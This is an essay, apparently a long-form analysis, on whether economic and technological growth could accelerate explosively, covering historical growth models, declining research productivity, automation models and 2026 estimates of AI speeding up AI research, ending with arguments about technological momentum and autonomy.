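*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes two million years of estimated world output as a few long eras of steady growth with jumps between them. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, first modeled output as the sum of several exponential curves, or growth modes. A fast-growing mode that starts very small has no visible effect for a long time, then overtakes the others and produces a jump. He preferred a second version, in which an old mode and a new one could also assist or replace each other, so that a transition could be gradual or sharp.

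| Mode | Doubling time, simple sum | Doubling time, preferred version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed, from 1730 | 58 years | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

Both versions differed from the data by less than 2 per cent on average, compared with 10 per cent for the best curve of von Foerster's type. A closer fit was to be expected, because each version has eight adjustable parameters and a simple hyperbola has two or three.

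Hanson suggested that a new mode may need an economy above some minimum size before it can start. He also noted that the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took around a century to double. He thought the industrial mode might have begun as a small, fast-growing network of specialists who exchanged knowledge, and that the rest of the economy eventually grew as fast. He called the evidence weak, but his analysis is one of the few attempts to find self-reinforcing growth in data from before that growth was large enough to affect total output.

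Hanson then asked what a further jump would look like if it resembled the earlier ones. In his preferred version, output would double every one to two and a half weeks. In a later abstract of the paper, he put the doubling time in days. This extrapolates from two or three transitions, and part of the predicted timing has already proved wrong, since the pattern of the earlier modes put the next one in 1976 or 1996. Growth within the industrial mode has also been slower than predicted. If growth had moved gradually toward a doubling time of 6.3 years, world output would have doubled about every 13 years between 2000 and 2020, but the actual doubling time was 19 years.

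### Roodman's fit to world output

David Roodman returned to smooth acceleration in a 2020 study for Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. His data run from 10,000 BC to 2019. The series begins at 1.6 billion dollars a year (at 1990 prices), which is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of 400 dollars. For most of history, the output estimates are population estimates converted into dollars, and several of the population figures are the same ones that Kremer and Hanson used. The three studies interpret much the same evidence, so they do not independently confirm one another.

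Roodman added a proper treatment of chance. In his model the growth rate can rise with the size of the economy, but random shocks also push output up or down, and their effects carry forward, so a plague sets back everything that comes after it. He fitted the model to the data and generated 10,000 alternative histories. Growth took off by 3000 BC in some of them and still had not by AD 5000 in others.

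Nearly every path simulated from 2019 diverged, although he had hoped that randomness would make divergence avoidable. The median date was 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either side. The fitted curve passes 500 trillion dollars ten years before that date and 30.7 quadrillion one year before. This corresponds to an elasticity of about 1.56, close to the value in the accelerating column of the previous section's table. Divergence is nearly certain only within the model, which leaves out the chance that its equation will stop describing the world.

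Roodman also tested for that by fitting the model to data up to 1700 and using it to predict output in 1820. The true figure was higher than about 95 per cent of the simulated ones. Output was again unexpectedly high in 1870 and 1913, but each figure from 1990 on was unexpectedly low. The nineteenth century therefore looks like an upward break from the earlier trend, and the recent past looks like a downward one. Roodman took the model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that human development is unstable and could end in a boom, a collapse or some mixture.

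His curve also implies growth of about 7 per cent a year in the early 2020s. The world economy managed roughly 3.

### How far the ancient figures can be trusted

The most thorough critique of smooth acceleration is *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) by Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance. Garfinkel examined the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century, and found very little support for it. As far as he could trace them, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC come from a single speculative paragraph in a book written decades earlier. Archaeologists' newer estimates, some based on radiocarbon dates, mostly show no clear steady acceleration. He thought that a single transition around the Industrial Revolution explained the evidence at least as well as smooth acceleration did.

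The early acceleration depends heavily on the estimate of world population in AD 1. Kremer uses 170 million in his main series, but his appendix also lists a range by the demographer John Durand whose midpoint is 300 million. With 300 million, and every other figure unchanged, growth is 0.043 per cent a year before AD 1 and 0.037 per cent between then and 1600, so the growth rate that doubled in the first table falls slightly.

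Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defended the view that growth accelerated smoothly in a comment on Garfinkel's essay. He conceded that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, but objected that the belief in separate agricultural and industrial revolutions rests on similar guesswork, and that a model with several jumps has many more ways to fit any data. His best evidence was the period after 1500, which has much better figures and poorly fits a model of three steady eras with sudden jumps between them. In Kremer's series, population growth rises from 0.25 per cent a year in the sixteenth century to 0.45 per cent in the late eighteenth, 0.8 per cent in the late nineteenth and 2 per cent in the 1960s.

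Modern growth is far faster than anything before it. Cold Takes' *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* allows that either continuous acceleration or a new growth mode could explain this. A gradual rise is consistent with both, since one industrial revolution that spread slowly from country to country would also produce it. Which explanation is right affects what we should expect next. If growth accelerated smoothly for ten thousand years, the feedback was strong enough to overcome diminishing returns under very different conditions. A single jump may have had a cause peculiar to its time, and would be little evidence about the chance of another.

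### Why population stopped following technology

Von Foerster's formula tracked world population fairly well until about 1993, according to a historian whom Gibbs interviewed. After that it failed completely. Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that by 2016 the formula had population doubling every five years. The actual growth rate peaked at 2.1 per cent in 1968 and has since fallen by more than half. At today's population of 8 billion, Kremer's line would give a growth rate above 4 per cent.

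The cause was the demographic transition. Medicine, sanitation and better food supplies reduced death rates first, while birth rates stayed high, so population surged. Birth rates then fell too. Economists have offered several reasons: more children survive, schooling makes each child more expensive, and women who can earn good wages give up more income when they spend time raising children.

Kremer had built this possibility into a fuller version of his model. Population takes time to respond to new technology, so when technology improves quickly enough, income rises above subsistence before population can catch up. If people with higher incomes choose smaller families, population growth eventually slows. On this account, the acceleration ended because it made people rich. Neither hunger nor overcrowding stopped it, although Gibbs recalls that many people in the 1960s feared famine, and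 von Foerster and his colleagues wrote that their descendants would be "squeezed to death".

Income per person could still have kept accelerating after that, but it did not in countries at the technological frontier, which cannot grow by copying others. In the United States it has grown at a roughly steady rate since 1870. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* likewise treats growth as roughly constant since 1900. World output grew quickly after 1950 partly because China and other poor countries adopted existing techniques, and such growth slows as they catch up.

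### Why more research did not bring faster growth

Steady growth at the frontier required a rapidly growing research effort. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured growth per researcher. They divided research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers to get the number of researchers the money could hire, then divided the growth rate of the product by that number. This ratio, research productivity, stays constant in Romer's model. The table gives the results from the working version (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017).

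| Field | Research effort rose | Research productivity fell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US economy, 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn, 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Soybeans, 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold |
| Wheat, 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold |
| Cotton, 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 4-fold |
| New drugs, 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold |
| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold |
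| Breast cancer, 1975–2006 | 16-fold | 23-fold |

For chips, the measure of research output is the number of transistors on a chip, which doubled about every two years throughout. For crops it is yield per acre, for drugs the number of new approvals, and for the two diseases years of life saved. The measure of research effort on the diseases is the number of clinical trials.

The size of the fall in research productivity depends on what counts as research. If the crop figures also include work on pesticides and herbicides, productivity falls 12-fold for corn and rises for cotton. Across all cancers, it fell almost fivefold per clinical trial but hardly at all per scientific paper, and it rose until the mid-1980s. These choices are unlikely to explain the general decline, however, since research productivity fell in more than 85 per cent of a sample of American companies.

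Research has become harder across the whole economy, even though new technologies replace old ones, as electricity followed steam. If new fields had made up for exhausted ones, 23 times the research effort should have brought much faster growth, but productivity growth fell by almost half.

These results concern percentage growth. Each chip researcher still adds far more transistors than one did in 1971, because the same percentage is now a much larger number. Bloom and colleagues suggest that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be a more accurate title for their paper. A loop can be strong even when research productivity falls steeply. Transistor counts grew by 35 per cent a year while research effort grew by 6.8 per cent, so the return to research, as the previous section defined it, was about 5. For corn, whose yields grew by about 1.5 per cent a year, it was between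 0.2 and 0.4. The chip figure overstates the strength of the loop, because twice as many transistors do not do twice as much research.

Chip-making has a feedback loop, because engineers use computers to design the next generation of chips. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* takes this example from the technologist Ramez Naam, who argued that such loops meet forces that slow them as they grow. Chips improved at the same fast exponential rate for over forty years, despite the feedback loop and an 18-fold increase in the number of researchers.

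### Whether ideas are really harder to find

Other evidence broadly agrees with Bloom and his colleagues. Clancy reviews this evidence in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* and finds that improvements take more and more research in many fields. Inventors also work in larger teams and are older when they first patent, as one would expect if they have more to learn before they can add anything.

The main challenge comes from patent data. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) followed the patents of all American firms over 45 years. Firms now obtain more patents per unit of research than they used to, and a rise in a firm's patenting is associated with faster growth in output per worker about as strongly as before. The part of firms' growth that patents do not account for has declined. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* similarly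 argues that ideas may have become harder to sell.

A patent count gives trivial and great ideas equal weight, so firms that patent more freely will seem more inventive. The steady link between patents and productivity makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, and the dispute remains open. Either way, a given amount of research is now accompanied by less growth. The two sides disagree about whether that research now produces fewer ideas or each idea now adds less to output. If each idea adds less, even a large increase in the supply of ideas would raise output less than one might hope.

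*Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* argues that although ideas get harder to find, people also get better at finding them, and that over the long run this improvement has usually outweighed the added difficulty. On this view, the slowdown of the last fifty years is the exception. This is a fair description of the past few centuries, but part of the improvement came from a growing number of researchers, and population growth no longer adds researchers as it once did.

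### Physical limits

No physical quantity can grow exponentially for ever, let alone faster than that. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, while sunlight reaches the Earth at about 170,000 terawatts. If energy use grew by 2 per cent a year, it would equal all of that sunlight in about 450 years.

The usual reply is that output measures value, which need not grow in step with energy or materials. Romer's example was iron oxide, which people once used only as a pigment and later, with better instructions for using the same material, put on tape to record films. This shows that output can far outgrow its physical inputs, but not that it can do so forever. If some goods always need a minimum of energy or land, they become bottlenecks.

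Growth might also hit limits suddenly. When Roodman added natural resources to a simulated economy, growth took off a thousand years earlier, but the economy then used up the resources and collapsed. He did not offer this as a forecast, because the simulation fixed the damage each unit of output does, whereas people can switch to cleaner energy. We can infer very little from physical limits about whether growth could accelerate from today's level, or how far the acceleration would go.

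### Looking for the start of an acceleration

In a 2015 paper, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, William Nordhaus, who shared the 2018 economics prize with Romer, worked out what signs of an approaching singularity should appear in economic statistics before total output took off. If computers and other capital could replace labour ever more easily, owners of capital would receive a growing share of income, capital would grow faster than output, and productivity growth would rise. Overall growth would also rise if consumers shifted their spending towards the goods whose production improves fastest. In mostly American data, he found that capital's share had increased, but productivity growth had not sped up and most of the other signs were missing. He concluded that a singularity was not near. These tests have an advantage over fitting curves to ancient populations because they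 examine the mechanism and anyone can repeat them as new figures appear.

The premise that the loop accelerates is well supported for the world from about 1500 to the 1960s and uncertain for the millennia before. It is false for the leading economies over the past century. Their growth was steady at best, and keeping it steady took a rapidly growing number of researchers. Forecasts that extended the older trend have done badly, including those that allowed for chance. But economists can identify why the trend broke. Better technology stopped producing more people, and people were the input that research depended on.

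## What changes when machines do the research

As long as people do the research, the larger research budgets of a richer economy go mostly to higher wages, and the share of the workforce doing research stays roughly the same. If machines could do the researchers' work, doubling output would pay for twice as many machines, or more if computers became cheaper. A human researcher takes about twenty-five years to grow up and train, while a company can start another copy of a program as soon as it has a computer to run it on.

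In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion" (quoted by Cunningham and colleagues). The growth equations do not support his certainty, because machine researchers would also make the easy discoveries first. At a return to research of 0.3, about the figure for corn, research effort has to rise by more than 3.3 per cent for every 1 per cent improvement in technology. Otherwise growth fades, even if machines do all the research.

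### Automation and weak links

The formal argument goes back to Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They treat AI as the latest stage of an automation that began with the Industrial Revolution, so a theory of its effects also has to fit the growth of the past two centuries. They start from a model that Joseph Zeira published in 1998, in which production consists of many tasks and machines take over more and more of them:

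output = A × K^α × L^(1 − α)

K is the stock of machines, L is labour and α is the share of tasks that machines do. Because people save part of their output and use it to build more machines, output per worker grows at the growth rate of A divided by 1 − α. If A grows by 1 per cent a year, output per worker grows by 1.5 per cent when machines do a third of the tasks, 2 per cent when they do half and 10 per cent when they do nine-tenths. Growth should therefore have sped up as automation spread, but in the United States both growth and capital's share of income were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century.

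Aghion and colleagues resolve this by assuming that the tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so the least productive ones limit output. A factory with a thousand engines and no brakes cannot make a working car. As machine-made goods become cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on them, and goods and services whose production improves slowly take up more of the economy. The economist William Baumol described this pattern in 1967. Farming is the standard example, because its share of national income shrank to a very low level as it became much more productive.

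If substitution between tasks is half as easy as in Zeira's model, and A stays fixed at 1, their equation becomes:

output = 1 / (s²/K + (1 − s)²/L)

Here s is the share of tasks that machines do. With unlimited machines, the first term vanishes and output cannot exceed L/(1 − s)². When machines do half the tasks, this limit is 4 times what the workers could produce unaided. It rises to 100 times at 90 per cent and 10,000 times at 99 per cent. Growth stops at the limit unless automation continues. If machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks every year, growth settles at about 2 per cent a year and can stay there for a very long time, even as the economy approaches full automation.

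The same reasoning applies to research. If one essential step still needs people, and their number is fixed, unlimited machines can speed up discovery only so far. If no step needs them, that limit disappears. Aghion and colleagues also mention a case in which AI slows or even ends growth. If human research remains necessary but AI makes it easier for rivals to take over an inventor's market, firms have less reason to pay for that research.

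### A network of research sectors

In Davidson and colleagues' 2026 model of automated research, the economy has several research sectors, and progress or automation in one can make research in another more productive. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips let programmers run more experiments. Because of these links, progress can accelerate across the sectors even if it would gradually slow in each one alone.

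In an example with two sectors, software and chips, a 1 per cent larger stock of ideas in either sector raises that sector's output of new ideas by 0.7 per cent. The cross-links in the table are the percentages by which the same 1 per cent increase raises the output of new ideas in the other sector.

| Software to chips | Chips to software | Combined strength | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.7 | fades |
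| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.1 | accelerates |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.7 | fades |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.1 | accelerates |

The combined strength is 0.7 plus the square root of the product of the two cross-links. (With more sectors, it is the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix of elasticities.) If only one sector helps the other, the product is zero and the combined strength stays at 0.7, however strong that help is. Even a weak link in the other direction can be enough to raise it.

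Automation strengthens these links. When people do all the research on chips, better AI does not increase the research effort. If AI does 5 per cent of the research tasks and the tasks combine as in Zeira's model, 1 per cent more AI work increases the research effort by 0.05 per cent.

Higher output also finances further research. Cunningham and colleagues use the network model to separate three contributions to AI progress. Better systems help to improve algorithms, the income they earn buys computing power and data for training, and it also buys computers for experiments and for running AI researchers. Growth accelerates if the three contributions add up to more than 1. For example, if the help with algorithms contributes 0.6, growth from research alone fades, but if the two uses of income add 0.25 each, the total is 1.1 and growth accelerates.

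Davidson and colleagues fitted a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. In it, full automation of software research plus 5 per cent automation in the other sectors produces a singularity within six years, so machines would not first have to take over most laboratories and factories.

The 100 per cent figure matters more than the 5 per cent figure, because the weak-link equation has a ceiling at 99 per cent automation but none at full automation. Nobody knows how hard the last few tasks in software research are to automate. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result "if task automation advances sufficiently fast", but this leaves the speed of automation unexplained. In the 2017 model, the same race between automation and the remaining human tasks could end in steady growth.

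The economic path also needs AI to raise output. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years. Six years is also a short time to build chip factories and power stations, and Ord showed that delays of fixed length rule out a true divergence. The simulation is best read as evidence that a nearly complete takeover of one sector could be enough for several years of accelerating growth, and as much weaker evidence about when this would happen.

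### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the strength of the loop within AI research. They measure technology by algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a system to a given level of ability. By 2026, training a system to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, took about 1/700 of the computing power it had originally taken. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds from scores on many tests. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores one point higher on this index than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.7.

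The loop sustains its own acceleration if:

return to research × research effort gained per index point × index points gained from better algorithms > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They set the last term, the number of points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7, at 6.5. A tripling of efficiency then adds about 7 points. Unless those 7 points triple research effort, the next tripling of efficiency will take longer than the last, so each point has to raise research effort by about 15 per cent.

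Cunningham and colleagues had only rough evidence of the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster at all. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 per cent per point, a little over half of the 15 per cent the loop needed. At 15 per cent per point, the engineers would have become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues therefore concluded that AI progress was not yet accelerating by itself.

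Nine per cent is probably too high as an average. Staff can misjudge their own speed, and engineering is only part of research, which also needs computers. Technical workers surveyed elsewhere reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a doubling over 16 points is only about 4 per cent per point. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed a different Anthropic staff survey and found that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

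The recent return may also be higher than the average. If the first 8 of the 16 points added nothing and the last 8 produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent return would be about 19 per cent per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is probably rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The threshold is no more certain, because published estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely, partly because some cover only the first stage of training and others the whole process. The table shows how much the threshold varies if research effort still triples every year.

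| Yearly rise in algorithmic efficiency | Research effort needed per index point |
| --- | --- |
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9 per cent per point would be enough. An error in the estimated growth of research effort could instead raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing fivefold a year while algorithms still improve threefold, the threshold rises to about 23 per cent. The gap between 9 and 15 per cent is therefore smaller than the uncertainty on either side of it. The calculation is more useful for identifying what AI companies would have to measure.

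### A faster pace at one company

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on unreleased models. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

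Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure falls to 1.4. Either the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or the company tunes its models less to such tests than its competitors do.

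METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train a model) was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

The doubled pace may not keep rising, because a large improvement in AI coding tools could speed up growth only temporarily, as a research subsidy does in Jones's model. The company was also still adding people and chips from outside during the speed-up. To identify self-sustaining acceleration, we would need to see the pace keep rising by more than the growth of these inputs can explain.

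Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, draws a stronger conclusion from the findings. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed the line that its safety policy calls dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. But one year of faster progress cannot establish whether it will compound. METR was more cautious about earlier models. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

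Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, highlights another result: METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that this included the analysis of bottlenecks. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) METR's judgement deserves some weight because the team saw the data and took no payment from Anthropic, but it covers only one company and one year.

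### Checkable work and everything else

The faster progress may also be confined to certain kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which are useful in the wider economy. AI research can accelerate even if only the narrow ones feed back into it. Algorithms could then improve ever faster while hospitals, building sites and most laboratories changed little.

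Developers train today's AI systems largely by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding success, which works best when a computer can check the answer at once. Epoch AI found acceleration in three of its measures of AI ability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where such checks are possible. Choosing a research direction is harder to teach this way, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was good.

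METR measures a model's time horizon as the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. On METR's original tasks, this horizon doubled every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding. Models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

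AI models' judgement is improving too. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Anthropic compared its models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers, the April 2026 model did better 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the 2025 models. The need for human judgement may therefore hold research back for only a few years, but that would still make a large difference to a six-year forecast.

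Research on drugs or batteries has to wait for cells to grow and materials to wear out. Mathematics has few such bottlenecks, because a mathematician needs no laboratory and a computer can check every step of a formal proof. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration may bring solutions to long-standing puzzles in mathematics while progress in messier fields stays slow.

Figures from Anthropic suggest that when AI speeds up only part of research, the whole speeds up by much less. Cunningham and colleagues cite a company report that the lines of code each engineer added per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, while METR found the models improving only about twice as fast as before. If coding had been 57 per cent of the work and became eight times as fast, while everything else took as long as before, research as a whole would go twice as fast.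 Even instantaneous coding would make it only 2.3 times as fast. The comparison is rough, because more code is not the same as more progress and the two figures cover different periods. It still fits the weak-link account better than one in which progress speeds up as much as the task that AI does best.

AI research also has weak links. Some improvements can only go so far. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest early gains where results are easy to check, such as making an existing model run faster, and smaller gains in designing new kinds of model. Growth would speed up at first, then slow down when the easy gains run out.

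### Chips, experiments and data

People and machines that do AI research test their ideas by running experiments on computers. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final training of its models, and experiments took most of the rest. If every idea needs a large experiment, a million extra researchers would spend most of their time waiting for computing power. If they can choose their experiments better or learn from small ones, computing power limits them much less. Economists have tried to measure how well research labour can replace experiments, but the results were inconclusive.

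Better algorithms may also depend on larger computers. One study found that algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale of training but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which an improved algorithm adds nothing without enough computing power to exploit it, so progress stops when the supply of chips stops growing. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because they expected to have large computers. With a fixed supply of chips, they might have looked for other kinds of algorithms, and we cannot tell from the record what they would have found.

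The supply of chips has been growing fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate from earlier in 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity was growing about 3.3-fold a year, or doubling every seven months. At that rate it would grow 23-fold in a little over two and a half years. Research effort in the whole American economy took some seventy years to grow that much. The computing power that developers use to train a leading model has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

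These figures weaken the claim that a shortage of chips is about to stop AI progress. They also show that much of that progress may depend on growing inputs. If algorithms improve threefold a year only because research effort also triples, outside investment is still the main driver of progress, rather than the self-reinforcing loop.

Data could be another limit. Much of what looks like progress in algorithms may come from better training data, and filtering out bad text seems to give a one-time gain. But companies can keep making new practice tasks for their models, and AI may help design them.

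### Paying for more machines

The economic loop already works within AI companies. Better models bring in revenue, which buys chips. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the leading companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 he could observe. Much of this acceleration comes from the changing mix of companies. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the overall growth rate would rise for a while as Anthropic became a larger part of the total, even if neither company's own growth rate rose.

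The companies still pay for most of their research and chips with investors' money. If investors expect large profits later, they can keep funding the companies for some years, which lets the loop run faster than current revenue would allow, but they can also change their minds and stop.

Even with patient investors, spending on AI cannot triple every year for long. If it started at 1 per cent of an economy's output, it would exceed the whole of that output in a little over four years. Long before then, either spending would have to grow more slowly or AI would have to raise output enough to pay for it. Better algorithms alone could sustain a narrow acceleration for a time, but AI that is good only at improving AI does little to enlarge the economy, whose output must pay for the chips. Finance is therefore a more serious obstacle than the current supply of chips, unless AI becomes useful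 across far more of the economy than executives have so far reported.

Investors also have to get data centres built, and people can refuse to have them nearby. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

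## Whether technology follows a course of its own

Local opponents can stop a data centre, but its developer may build it in the next county instead. If technology ends up in much the same place whatever people refuse, the loop has a direction of its own, as the argument for a loss of control requires. Writers on this question often run together four claims:

- determinism: technology is the main cause of changes in society
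- autonomy: technology develops by its own logic, whatever people want from it
- momentum: large technical systems become harder to redirect as they grow and age
- inevitability: people make roughly the same inventions in roughly the same order, wherever they start

Each of these claims can be true without the others. Technology could transform society even if people had freely chosen every machine, and two countries could make the same inventions in the same order but use them differently.

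### Electricity in London and Chicago

Determinism fits part of the history of electricity. American households paid 544 cents for a kilowatt-hour in 1892 and 10 cents in 1970, in 2004 money. The country used about 350 times as much electricity in 1973 as in 1900, calculated from the growth rates in Hirsh and Sovacool's *Technological Systems and Momentum Change*. Cheap power changed how people cooked, worked and spent their evenings.

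But the same machines had different results in different places. The historian Thomas Hughes compared several countries' power systems, and his *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (1991) describes how far London had fallen behind Chicago by the early twentieth century. Chicago had a single system with a few large power stations and low costs. Greater London had 65 electricity companies and authorities, 70 small stations and 10 different frequencies, and its power was expensive. British physics and engineering were as good as anyone's, and London's suppliers could buy American and German equipment. London fell behind because a series of laws, beginning in 1882, kept supply within the boundaries of parishes and other local authorities so that local governments could regulate it or buy it. Britain's electrical engineers complained that these boundaries were "mostly of medieval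 ecclesiastical origin". American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, drawing on Hughes's work, recounts that nervous councils in some small English towns held up electrification for years.

If technology follows a course of its own, the cheaper electricity system should win whatever voters prefer. In London it took a long time to win, because for a generation politicians cared more about local government than about efficiency. Parliament did set up a board in 1926 to link the best power stations into a national grid, but it did so because politicians had come to care about efficiency.

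The history of the light bulb supports the view that some inventions are inevitable. In *Convergence*, Kelly (2010) cites historians who list 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Thomas Edison. Somebody was going to light houses with electricity, but the power could have come either from small neighbourhood stations, as Edison planned, or from the large, distant ones that replaced them.

### How the American grid gained and lost momentum

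Hughes introduced the idea of momentum to describe what happened next. He meant a "mass of technological, organizational and attitudinal components" that tends to keep growing in the same direction. *Momentum*, a paper on the concept, places it between the view that technology's course is inevitable and the view that people can make whatever they please.

Hirsh and Sovacool trace how the American electric grid acquired momentum. In 1892 Samuel Insull took over one of Chicago's roughly twenty electricity firms, and by 1907 he had merged them into a near-monopoly. His company installed a 5-megawatt steam turbine in 1905. By 1972 American utilities were buying 1,300-megawatt machines, because large ones produced cheaper power. A steam pipe with three times the circumference, for example, carries nine times as much steam. Insull also campaigned for state regulation, which protected utilities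 from competitors and made it cheaper for them to borrow. Universities set up courses to train the engineers, banks earned money from the loans, and customers enjoyed falling prices. All these people had reasons to want the system to keep growing, so momentum can arise from human interests without a separate technical logic.

In the 1960s the improvements stopped. Turbine blades distorted in the biggest machines, and the most efficient plants kept breaking down. Fuel prices jumped in 1973. Five years later Congress passed an energy law with an obscure section that encouraged small plants, including ones that use waste heat, wind or sunlight. These plants proved competitive, and legislators began to ask why utilities still needed a monopoly. Companies other than utilities owned 1.5 per cent of American generating capacity in 1992 and 34.7 per cent in 2003.

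Hughes thought that momentum changes through "a confluence of contingency, catastrophe and conversion", and this case had some of each. People changed the system's direction, but Congress had not set out to end the monopoly. The 1978 law therefore shows that a mature system can change direction, but not that anyone can control which direction it takes. *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, by Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, extends Hughes's account to what happens to large systems after they have gained momentum. Systems do not keep getting harder to change as they age.

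### Ellul's argument that technique enlarges itself

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul made the best-known case that technology is autonomous in a 1954 book, translated as *The Technological Society*. He used "technique" to mean all methods rationally designed to be as efficient as possible, including filing systems, advertising and police work as well as machines. He thought that earlier societies used few techniques and fitted them to their way of life, and that this changed around 1800. *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique* (Heystee, 2023) sets out his argument.

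1. Once people can measure the results of rival methods, they adopt the most efficient. Nobody really decides, any more than one decides whether 4 is greater than 3.
2. Each success leads people to apply technique more widely, and each application creates problems that only more technique can solve. Factories make more goods, so people have to live close together to make and buy them. Crowded cities then need planners and mass entertainment.
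3. Because techniques depend on one another, people cannot keep the good ones and drop the rest.
4. Technique therefore spreads to every country and every part of life.
5. Efficiency becomes the standard by which people judge everything, so no other standard is left from which they could object.

Ellul often wrote as if technique did things by itself. Heystee explains that Ellul did not mean this literally, since technique exists only in what people and machines do.

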